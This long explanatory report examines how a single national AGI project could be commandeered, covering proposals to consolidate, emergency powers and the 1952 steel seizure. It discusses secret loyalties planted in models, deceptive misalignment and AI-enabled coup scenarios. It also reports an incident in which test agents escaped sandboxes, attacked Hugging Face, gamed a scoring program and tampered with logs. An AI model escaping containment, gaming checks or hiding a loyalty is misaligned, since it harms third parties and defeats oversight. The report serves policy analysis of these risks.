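# How a Single National AGI Project Could Be Commandeered

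## A single national AGI project and what it means to commandeer one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. A consolidated AGI project is one organisation, run or directed by the state, that alone trains a country's most advanced AI systems. No country has publicly set up such a project as of December 2026. But since 2024, a commission of the US Congress has called for something close to one, a former OpenAI researcher has predicted one, and a dispute has developed over whether the American government should own AI companies outright.

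Commandeering, or capturing, a single national AGI project means gaining effective control of it and using it for purposes that its lawful overseers did not approve or could not check. The captor might be the head of government, a faction in the army or ruling party, or a few people who work inside the project.

### How firms train frontier AI, and which firms do it

"Frontier" AI means the most capable systems at a given time. To build such a system, a company starts with a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions or more adjustable numbers. Computers feed the network text, images and code, have it predict what comes next, and change the numbers slightly after each error. This first stage, called pre-training, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The company then trains the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings, and tasks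 whose results a program can check, until the model can write software or complete a long assignment. The resulting numbers are called the model weights. They fit on a handful of hard drives, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the system. The chips and data centres needed to train and run models are called compute.

In the United States, competing private firms do this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Several Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do it too. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, says that on 30 November 2026 the heads of several of the American firms called within hours of each other for limits on what they build. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to make the limits law. Eleven weeks after his first such appeal, Congress had passed nothing. The report also says that many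 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. This bears on capture because, if they are right, the best systems exist only inside the organisations that trained them, and outsiders have to guess what those systems can do.

### The proposals to consolidate

The most official proposal is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security, and all twelve members voted for the report. The commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", modeled on the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to race to AGI and acquire it. It defined AGI as systems that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task".

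The recommended measures are more modest than the analogy implies. Congress would let the executive sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top priority grade under the Defense Production Act. That 1950 law lets the president put defense orders first, allocate materials and demand information from companies. The recommendation would not merge the laboratories, so a government could carry it out in full and still end up with four or five competing projects, each better funded than before.

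Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund. According to Fortune (2025), his self-published 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) made him known seemingly overnight. In its chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that some form of state AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected a few frightening demonstrations to convince Washington that AI is a decisive military technology. Congress would then appropriate trillions for chips and power, the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would accept vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He expected them to work for a joint venture of cloud companies, laboratories and government, with ties to the Pentagon like those of Boeing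 or Lockheed Martin, rather than for the army.

Aschenbrenner called his claim mainly descriptive, though he also thought government command would be safer than command by a chief executive. His main practical reason was that he doubted any private company could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, starts from the same fear and says Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory already. Aschenbrenner admitted that almost no one had thought through who would command the merged project and who would check the commander.

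In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the forecast with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technical predictions he examined were on course, but most of the political ones were not. He found no merger, no trillions from Congress and no use of the Defense Production Act for such a project. These results are provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 and beyond.

State involvement does not always lead towards a single project. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that consolidation is not inevitable, because a government worried about security can work through defence contracts and partnerships while several projects carry on. The note also distinguishes a consolidated project that gives unchecked power to a few well-connected people from one that is accountable and has real checks on it. The word "Manhattan" may also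 do some harm by encouraging planners to copy a bomb programme. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

### The nationalisation debate of 2026

The argument over ownership picked up in June 2026. On 5 June, President Trump told journalists that a partnership between the public and the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) described one version, in which OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund" and Anthropic would stay out. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of each large AI company.

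Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, responded within days in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguished "hard" nationalisation, meaning government ownership, from "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes or profit-sharing. He rejected both because they rest on the premise that AI matters too much to leave to competing firms. He argued that a society finds out which ideas work through markets, and that once the state co-owns AI systems, officials must decide which firms to support and which technical approaches go ahead. He thought taxes and generally applicable rules could address the real worries with less harm to innovation, speech and freedom. The dispute did not follow party lines. A month later, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) attacked Republicans for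 backing government stakes they would once have called socialist.

The bluntest call for hard nationalisation came from the left in the autumn. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argued that a handful of untrustworthy owners hold a weapon of mass destruction and that the public cannot see into their laboratories. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, perhaps because France paid heavily for the industries it nationalised in the 1980s. He replied three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that the owners should receive no compensation. He called it "a sovereignty question" and named the Defense Production Act as the legal means.

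Some positions fall in between. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* takes as its model the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public body through which the United States extended its control over hydroelectric power. Kim also reports proposals for "golden shares" that would give a government a veto when public safety is at stake.

Ackerman and Thierer disagree about whether AI is a weapon, which would make private ownership look bizarre, or an ordinary industry with some dangerous products, which would make public ownership look like a serious mistake. Neither view settles who gives the orders after a government takeover. In practice, whoever runs the executive branch at the time controls any shares or laboratories transferred to "the public", and the Defense Production Act, which Ackerman proposes using, gives its powers to the president.

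### Why the Genesis Mission is something else

The United States already has a large state AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump compared to the Manhattan Project. He started it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which put the Department of Energy in charge. The department is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, use it to train models for particular sciences, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and run research. The mission's director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop in *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that people overlook that "it's AI for something — for science, for engineering".

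The companies in the Genesis Mission remain separate. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia as partners, several of which compete hard with one another. By the first anniversary, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, industry had pledged $2.5 billion in compute, model access and similar contributions, alongside more than $5 billion from about fifteen federal agencies. So the government is borrowing frontier models from the firms, whereas a consolidated project would be the only maker of such models. Much of the work is spread across research awards, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects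 in the first year.

*The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) attributes classified AI development to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile. This is the part closest to a weapons programme, but it is far from sole control of the country's best systems. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026, is not a consolidated project either. According to his post, printed in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), its task is to coordinate federal efforts.

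### Three kinds of captor

A head of government starts with the most control over the project. He or she appoints its managers and can usually dismiss them, and most of the staff will presume that an order from the top is lawful. A head of government who captured the project could use it to carry out what political scientists call a self-coup, in which a leader already in office seizes power by setting aside the legal limits on that office.

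A faction is a group inside the state, army or ruling party that acts together against the lawful chain of command. Its members might be officers whose troops guard the data centres, or party officials who control appointments. Unlike a president, they have to bypass a superior who is entitled to stop them.

People inside the project may hold no political office, but they have access to the system and an understanding of it that their supervisors lack. They could use the model in secret or build a secret loyalty into it, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. This loyalty might become apparent only long after other agencies had come to depend on the system.

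### Telling capture from command

The definition is easy to apply to factions and insiders, because they have no right to the command they take. It is harder to apply to a president, who does have that right. If Congress placed an AGI project in an executive department, the president would routinely direct it, so giving it orders would not be enough to count as commandeering it. Giving it bad orders would not be enough either, because elected leaders are entitled to make mistakes.

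A more useful test has two parts, diversion and evasion. Diversion means using the project for something outside its authorised purpose. Evasion means preventing the bodies meant to check the project, such as congressional committees, inspectors general and courts, from learning what it does or acting on what they learn. Either is grounds for the charge of commandeering, and the charge is very hard to rebut when both are present.

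Suppose Congress has funded a project for national defence and scientific research. The president has a dozen engineers use copies of its best model to spy on the opposition, reading private messages and identifying the officials most likely to resist a postponed election. He puts the work in a compartment, a classified programme open only to people on an access list, and leaves the oversight committees off the list. When one engineer objects, he revokes her security clearance, the permission to see classified information that the executive can grant, suspend or revoke. This is clearly both diversion and evasion, even though he holds office lawfully and gave each order through the proper chain of command.

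Now suppose foreign hackers black out part of the power grid. The president orders the same project to drop its research for two months and use all its compute to find security flaws in the grid's software. He overrules the director, and three senior researchers resign. The committees hear of it the next day and can call witnesses. This is ordinary command, even if the order is foolish, because Congress funded the project for defence and nobody has hidden anything.

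The Manhattan Project was perhaps never commandeered, but it had little protection against it. Roosevelt wanted a bomb to use in the war, and the project built one, so nothing was diverted. But nearly all the legislators who voted for the money had no way to check how he spent it. Aschenbrenner remarks in a footnote to *The Project* that Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about it, though a few congressional leaders did learn of the bomb in 1944. He suggests that the key officials of an AGI project should need Senate confirmation. Whether Roosevelt was evading oversight is less clear. The secrecy was aimed at Germany and Japan, which counts in his favour, but it also meant that Congress would probably not have noticed if he had turned the project to some private end.

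The diversion test works only if someone other than the commander wrote down the project's purpose. Trump wrote the purpose of the Genesis Mission himself, in broad terms that run from scientific discovery to "global strategic leadership". The energy secretary reports to the president and revises the mission's list of challenges every year to suit the administration's priorities. The White House order gives outsiders no rights they could enforce in court. A president could hardly divert a project with a charter like that, because he could widen its purpose by signing a new order. Congress still controls the money, and FedScoop reports that both chambers refused the $1.2 billion the White House wanted for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office.

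Evasion requires overseers with some independence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes a Chinese political system that demands absolute loyalty to Xi Jinping and leaves few avenues for dissent. If that is accurate, a Chinese leader who used a national project for his own ends would have almost nobody to evade. The test would identify a rebellious faction there far more easily than it would identify the leader. A compliant American Congress would create the same problem by authorising in advance whatever the president wanted to do.

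### Theft, nationalisation and regulation

Someone who commandeers the project keeps its data centres, staff and official standing, so he doesn't need to copy the weights. An engineer who gives the model a secret loyalty does this. If he instead smuggles out a copy of the weights, he is a thief. He has to find compute elsewhere, and the project carries on under its old command.

Lawful nationalisation changes a project's owner in public, under rules that courts can review. Ackerman's confiscation would not be commandeering if Congress legislated for it and judges upheld it, even though many people would call it robbery. Someone could still commandeer the nationalised project later.

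Regulation limits what a company may do but lets it choose its work within those limits, which can be severe. Ya Libnan reports that Amodei's proposals of November 2026 include independent audits, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, and government authority to block training or release. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objected that Amodei's plan amounts to "regulatory capture", by which he meant rules that only large firms can afford to follow. In this separate sense of "capture", companies bend the state's rules to their own advantage.

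An official who has only the power to forbid a company's work can gain some power to direct it by demanding something in return for approval. If a regulator approves a model only after the company agrees to use it for a political favour to the president, the regulator has begun to command the company's work for a purpose that no statute authorises.

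## What a captor must control and what control would allow

A captor has to make the AI system work for him and stop other people from interfering. He can do both by controlling six parts of a project: the weights, the compute, the training process with its written rules, the user accounts and logs, the decisions about who gets the system, and the staff. In a private firm, the chief executive can reach most of these, though a board may restrain him and he may rent his data centres from someone else. In a national project, officials would control these parts instead. The last column of the table is partly guesswork, since the law founding the project could divide the powers differently.

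| Part of the project | Who holds it in a private firm | Who would probably hold it in a national project |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Security and infrastructure teams | A security office at a guarded site |
| Compute | The firm, or the cloud companies it rents from | The government, or cloud companies under contract to it |
| Training process and written rules | Research leaders, with executives approving the rules | The project director and the department above him |
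| Accounts and logs | Security and engineering staff | Security officers, who also decide on clearances |
| Deployment decisions | Executives, sometimes with a board or safety committee | A cabinet secretary or the head of government |
| Staff | Managers, who compete with rival firms for them | Managers, with no rival frontier employer in the country |

The weights are of little use without compute, and a captor who holds only this year's weights will fall behind whoever trains next year's model. Firms still guard their weights closely. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model at the time, and encrypted the saved copies of the weights, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

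Someone who controls only the data centres can switch the system off or ration it, but still needs a model to make use of the compute. Rationing can matter a great deal, because a model does better on hard problems when it has more computing time. The number of copies matters too, since an official who can run a million copies of a model can do more than one who can run only ten copies of the same model.

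The training process gives a captor the deepest control. Developers write a "model spec", a document that describes how the model should behave, then train the model to follow it, and every copy inherits the result. A new spec has no effect until the project has trained and deployed a model on it. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, is quicker and can remove the rules from an existing model. Researchers fine-tune models routinely, so one more run would not necessarily look suspicious.

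Control of accounts and logs probably comes closest to being enough on its own. Developers may hold versions of a model without the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. A person who has an account on such a version, and who decides what the logs record and who reads them, can use the system until somebody notices. Meanwhile, everyone else keeps the data centre running for him.

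Whoever controls deployment decides who else has the system. These decisions begin before any public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards. Control over deployment lets a captor deny the legislature or the opposition a system as good as his own, though it doesn't by itself get any work done for him.

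The staff operate every other part of the project, so a captor they obey needs to control nothing else. But they can also refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Their power to obstruct a captor will shrink if AI systems take over their work.

### From command of the AI to command of the state

Rulers have always needed soldiers to carry out their orders, officials to administer them and workers to keep the economy going, and each group can obstruct a leader who goes too far. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that sufficiently advanced AI would end this dependence. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, cyber offence and strategic planning. They acknowledged that such systems were far beyond anything available at the time.

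The authors don't expect AI workers to be obedient to one leader by default, since courts, legislators and the press would push for systems that put the law first. But they worry about how the decision would go in practice. Suppose tension with a rival power is rising and the army buys robots to replace some of its soldiers. The head of state insists on being able to command them as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and in the rush nobody settles which prevails when the two conflict. In some situations the robots will then carry out an illegal order.

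On the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson said that American soldiers would probably not help a president carry out a coup, because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal too. But he said it might be completely legal under current law to program military robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief. The robots wouldn't have to make up the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stood aside.

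AI could replace civilian officials too. Governments leave many of their legal powers partly unused because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and enforce the law selectively against opponents, without relying on clerks who might stall or leak information. Strikes would lose much of their force. Even the people who helped him into power would be replaceable, which is why Forethought thinks such a regime could be unusually stable.

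All this requires the army and the ministries to have adopted AI widely, which takes time and is partly visible. Capturing the project doesn't by itself give anyone an obedient army, and secret loyalties don't help much until other institutions use the model. The captor's immediate gain is exclusive access, which begins as soon as a few people can use a very capable system and nobody else has anything comparable.

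Davidson describes the usual executive coup as a long struggle, with many reversals, between a leader and the institutions that check him. A leader with much better advice than his opponents would lose less often. One of Forethought's scenarios starts with a head of state who cites national security to move all frontier AI development into a new agency. He gets personal access to a huge AI workforce skilled in law, persuasion and political strategy. His party wins landslides. He has the AI attack critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature with little opposition.

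In another scenario, a president keeps the best cyber capabilities for himself and a few officials. When the legislature opposes him, he hacks into the army's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. A captor might also build his own force. Today that takes so many people and so much time that someone would notice, but AI systems that design weapons and run automated factories could do it with hardly any human staff.

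Some of these scenarios are better supported than others. A flaw in a computer system either gives an attacker access or doesn't, but an election depends on millions of people and on events that no adviser controls. The authors say they don't know how large an advantage AI would have over people in political strategy. They still recommend sharing such capabilities widely because they think the danger is likely enough to justify it.

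### How many AI workers a project could run

Forethought estimates that by 2030 a single project could command the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. The estimate starts with the human brain, which the authors take to do the equivalent of between 10^13 and 10^17 arithmetic operations a second. They then assume that AI systems in 2030 get as much useful work out of each operation as a brain does. The number of copies a project could run is its total computing speed divided by the brain's. An AI system can also work all 8,760 hours in a year, against about 1,800 for the average American worker, so each copy counts as almost five people:

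workers = (operations per second available ÷ operations per second of one brain) × (8,760 ÷ 1,800)

Both ends of the range imply that the project can do about 10^23 operations a second. If a brain needs 10^17, the project can run a million copies, or about 5 million workers. If a brain needs only 10^13, it can run ten billion copies, or about 50 billion workers. The ten-thousandfold spread comes entirely from not knowing how much computing a brain does.

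At the low end, 5 million AI workers would equal a quarter of the world's full-time research and development workforce, which is about 20 million people by a count the authors cite. They would still be overwhelming if the captor put all of them on one problem, such as breaking into military networks, but they would not outweigh the rest of the world's research in general. The authors add that very skilled systems might raise the totals tenfold or more, and that the captor could run fewer systems at higher speed. A system that thinks ten times faster than a person and never stops does as much thinking in one day as a person does in 30 eight-hour workdays.

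These figures depend mostly on the assumption about efficiency. If AI systems in 2030 need a hundred times as many operations as a brain for the same work, every figure is a hundred times smaller. A captor would also have to take compute away from paying customers and from training the next model, or settle for a smaller workforce.

### Which of these capabilities exist in late 2026

Cyber offence has advanced furthest. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September,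 OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

OpenAI based this on automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from twenty recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had known about. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened web browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the same restriction. OpenAI did this for safety, but it also means the developer chooses who may use the strongest version.

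OpenAI was judging its own product, and Liu (2026), in *模型太强而不敢发布”？*, reported from China that some people dismiss such warnings as boasting. But the restrictions also inconvenience OpenAI's customers, which makes pure marketing a less likely explanation. Still, a model that can break into a browser can't yet seize an army in the way Forethought describes, because no army has replaced its soldiers with robots that a hacker could take over.

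Research ability is advancing quickly too. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees told Axios the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used a research version of Anthropic's Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. The communities around the proof-checking software Lean said they had verified the proof. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that another Claude model designed quantum circuits in a loop with an automatic evaluator, with no human input between rounds. Liu reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks an "avalanche" of basic advances in AI research could begin as early as 2027. A secret arms industry would also need automated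 factories and capable robots.

On persuasion, Davidson cited from memory a study in which AI-written Reddit posts ranked near the top when compared with those of human commenters, though his interviewer expected that the study would never be published. Davidson expected AI skill at strategic planning to arrive later than skill at coding or mathematics, because a program can check a proof at once, while nobody can judge a political plan until its effects have spread through a whole society.

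Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, without a seizure. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Exame's account of the report, one option under discussion is to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories. At present, two or more rival firms would each hold such a model. After consolidation, only one organisation would, and the same cautious decision would give its managers a capability that nobody else in the country could match.

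### Whether a captor would control the systems

A captor may be unable to control the systems he has captured. OpenAI failed to control its own models in July 2026, when it was testing several models' hacking skills, with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public, inside "sandboxes" (isolated virtual computers). The models broke out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release.

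The trouble had started in May, when agents (copies of a model working on their own) began leaving each other notes on an internal software service and used it to reach the internet. In early July their traffic crashed the service. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and the tests resumed. An internal team had seen some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the crash didn't grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and from 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

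METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in the exchanges. Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and some tried to tamper with logs. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July, so the investigators' account leaves out the weeks of warnings.

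The agents were pursuing their assigned task far beyond its limits, not rebelling. They were often working on problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused, but another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The effort was pointless, because the real scoring program never made the check they were trying to defeat.

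A coup needs secrecy and good timing, and agents like these could ruin both by attacking a third party unprompted. The risk would be especially high for a captor, who would want a model without guardrails and few colleagues watching it. OpenAI also reduced safeguards for its July tests, but it still had a security department. OpenAI's later tests suggest that developers can reduce the problem. In simulations based on the incident, its older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. That September, however, another internal model got around security controls and reached the internet, and OpenAI paused work on most of its capable models.

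Forethought replies that unreliable AI doesn't remove the danger of a coup. It is concerned about deceptive misalignment, in which a system has its own aims but obeys while obedience serves them. A captor fooled by such systems could use them to carry out a successful coup, then rule until they took power from him. Forethought concedes that openly misaligned AI would make an attempt less likely, since few people would stake their lives on soldiers they could see disobeying.

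The misalignment in the July incident was visible, at least once OpenAI had looked, so it might make a sensible captor hesitate. But OpenAI tightened its controls and restarted its large training run on 28 August, less than seven weeks after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. A leader who feared losing office before the next election might wait less and check less carefully.

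## Emergency powers

The US Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers. Congress has granted them through ordinary statutes, and they take effect only when a president invokes them. A president who wanted to take control of a private AI company quickly would have to find a statute that applies or claim a power that no statute grants.

### How a national emergency begins and ends

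The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president alone decide that a national emergency exists, and it doesn't define "emergency." The president signs a proclamation, sends it to Congress, publishes it, and names the statutes whose powers he means to use. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, counts 137 statutory powers that may become available when the president declares an emergency, and 13 more that require a declaration by Congress. The powers cover subjects from farming to troop deployments, and each has its own conditions.

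Presidents sometimes talk as if declaring an emergency gave them whatever power they need. Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the center's national security work, gives an example in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025). President Trump had taken control of the police in Washington, D.C., under a law that limits this to 30 days unless Congress extends it. As the deadline approached, he said he would declare a national emergency to keep control, but none of the 137 powers concerns that police force.

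An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which presidents do routinely. The emergency that President Carter declared in 1979 over the hostages in Iran was still in effect in February 2026. The act requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency. In practice Congress doesn't do this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025).

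The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in both houses, without the president's approval. But in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't overturn executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto. Congress then amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and 34 senators are enough to sustain that veto and keep the emergency in force. As the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, points out, the change raised the threshold for ending an emergency against the president's will from a simple majority to two-thirds of both houses.

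By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and only one had become law, which President Biden signed in 2023 to end the Covid-19 emergency. In February 2026, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency Trump had declared to impose tariffs on Canada. AP (2026) called the vote largely symbolic, even though six Republicans had joined the Democrats. With the same turnout, overriding a veto in the House would have taken 287 votes, 68 more than the resolution got.

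Trump declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, while Biden declared eleven in four years. Goitein, who campaigns for tighter limits on emergency powers, thinks none of the nine was a necessary response to a true emergency. The administration would dispute her view of each case, but judging by the numbers alone, declaring an emergency seems easy. The serious obstacles to using these powers are the wording of the individual statutes and the courts' willingness to enforce it.

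### Powers that could reach an AI laboratory

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. To use it, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president may then investigate, block, regulate, "direct and compel" or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". An AI company can easily meet the foreign-interest condition. The Japanese investor SoftBank, for example, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Presidents have already applied the act to AI, as Biden did in August 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI firms.

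IEEPA is much weaker as a way to take property. Goitein explains that the president may seize only property belonging to a foreign enemy, and only when the country is in armed hostilities or has been attacked. One of Trump's lawyers still urged him to seize voting machines under the act after the 2020 election. Trump seriously considered it but didn't do it. The act also exempts "information or informational materials". Two federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020, and a company might argue that it covers model weights too.

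A president could therefore use IEEPA to freeze a laboratory's accounts or cut it off from foreign customers and suppliers, which might ruin it. The words "direct and compel" come closest to a power of command, but they apply to dealings in foreign-owned property, and reading them as permission to choose what a laboratory trains would be a stretch. The threat of a freeze may be more useful than the freeze itself to someone trying to commandeer the project, because managers who expect to lose access to the laboratory's accounts might agree to a favour.

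Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 looks more like a power of command. Once the president proclaims a national emergency, he may close radio stations or hand them to a government department for its "use or control". If he proclaims a war or a threat of war, he may do the same with facilities for "wire communication". In both cases the government must compensate the owners.

The statute's definition of wire communication includes equipment and services "incidental" to transmission. Government lawyers could argue that this covers data centres, since they contain cables and send model outputs over the internet. The argument is stronger for network equipment than for the chips that train a model, because training doesn't send messages. On the more natural reading, a president could disconnect a laboratory from its customers but couldn't run its models.

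Someone who already controls a national project could still benefit from disconnecting other AI services. He could use section 706 to take them offline in a crisis, or IEEPA to cut off their supply of foreign chips. Either step could widen the gap between his systems and everyone else's, and he might then never need to command a private laboratory.

The Insurrection Act, a set of laws passed between 1792 and 1874, lets the president use the armed forces inside the country to put down unrest and enforce the law. It requires no declaration under the National Emergencies Act. Its conditions are vague, it has no time limit, and courts have traditionally let the president judge whether the conditions are met. But the soldiers may only restore order and enforce existing law, and the act does not authorize anyone to requisition or run a business.

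Soldiers can have influence that the law doesn't give them. If protesters blocked a data centre and the president sent troops to reopen it, the troops would control the gates, and the engineers inside might not feel free to refuse a request. A physical takeover can also be very quick. The ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* describes how 30 soldiers with rifles and an executive order marched into the Chicago headquarters of the retailer Montgomery Ward in April 1944 to enforce a wartime federal seizure during a labour dispute. The Insurrection Act alone would not have authorised that seizure.

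The least known powers, if they are powers at all, are in the Presidential Emergency Action Documents, which are orders that officials draft in advance for a president to sign in a catastrophe. The practice began under Eisenhower as part of planning for nuclear war, and the government has never published any of the documents. In testimony to Congress, the Brennan Center called the public record "scant". Old official files mention drafts on detaining civilians and censoring the news. Papers that the center later obtained from George W. Bush's presidential library indicate that at least one draft concerned section 706.

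A draft order that a president signs is only as valid as the statute or constitutional claim behind it. But having the draft ready saves the days that lawyers would otherwise spend writing and arguing, and the people who receive the order may have no time to check whether it is lawful. Nobody outside a small circle of officials knows whether any of the drafts mention AI or, if they do, whether they would claim command of a laboratory or only restrict it.

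### The steel seizure of 1952

No president has seized an AI company. The closest precedent is President Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills in April 1952, while American troops were fighting in Korea. The steelworkers' union had called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. At 9:50 p.m. on April 8, Truman signed *Executive Order 10340* (1952), which told the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's mills and keep them running. The list attached to the order has 86 entries, including subsidiaries, but a Truman Library photograph caption gives 74 companies and an encyclopedia article, *Executive Order 10340 (1952)*, gives 87.

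Sawyer told the steel companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States, under his direction. Legal control of the industry changed overnight, but the same people kept making the steel. A government that seized an AI laboratory would probably also try to keep its managers in place, since few officials could run one.

Truman claimed that the Constitution gave him the power to order the seizure as chief executive and commander in chief, and he didn't rely on any statute. The Defense Production Act allowed some seizures at the time, but the government called the Act's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, and Congress did nothing. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

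The courts worked quickly, as the text of the case on FindLaw shows. A district judge ordered Sawyer to give up the mills on 30 April. The appeals court suspended that order the same day, so the government kept them. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May and barred Sawyer from changing the workers' terms on his own while the case was pending. It heard arguments on 12 May and ruled against Truman by six votes to three on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. Truman returned the mills at once, and the strike went ahead.

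Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected allowing seizures in labour disputes. Black also held that the president's power as commander in chief did not extend to taking private property at home to keep factories open.

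Later courts have relied more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who thought the president's power depends on what Congress has done. It is greatest when he acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he is in "a zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. If he acts against the will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category, because Congress had set out several procedures for taking property and Truman had used none of them.

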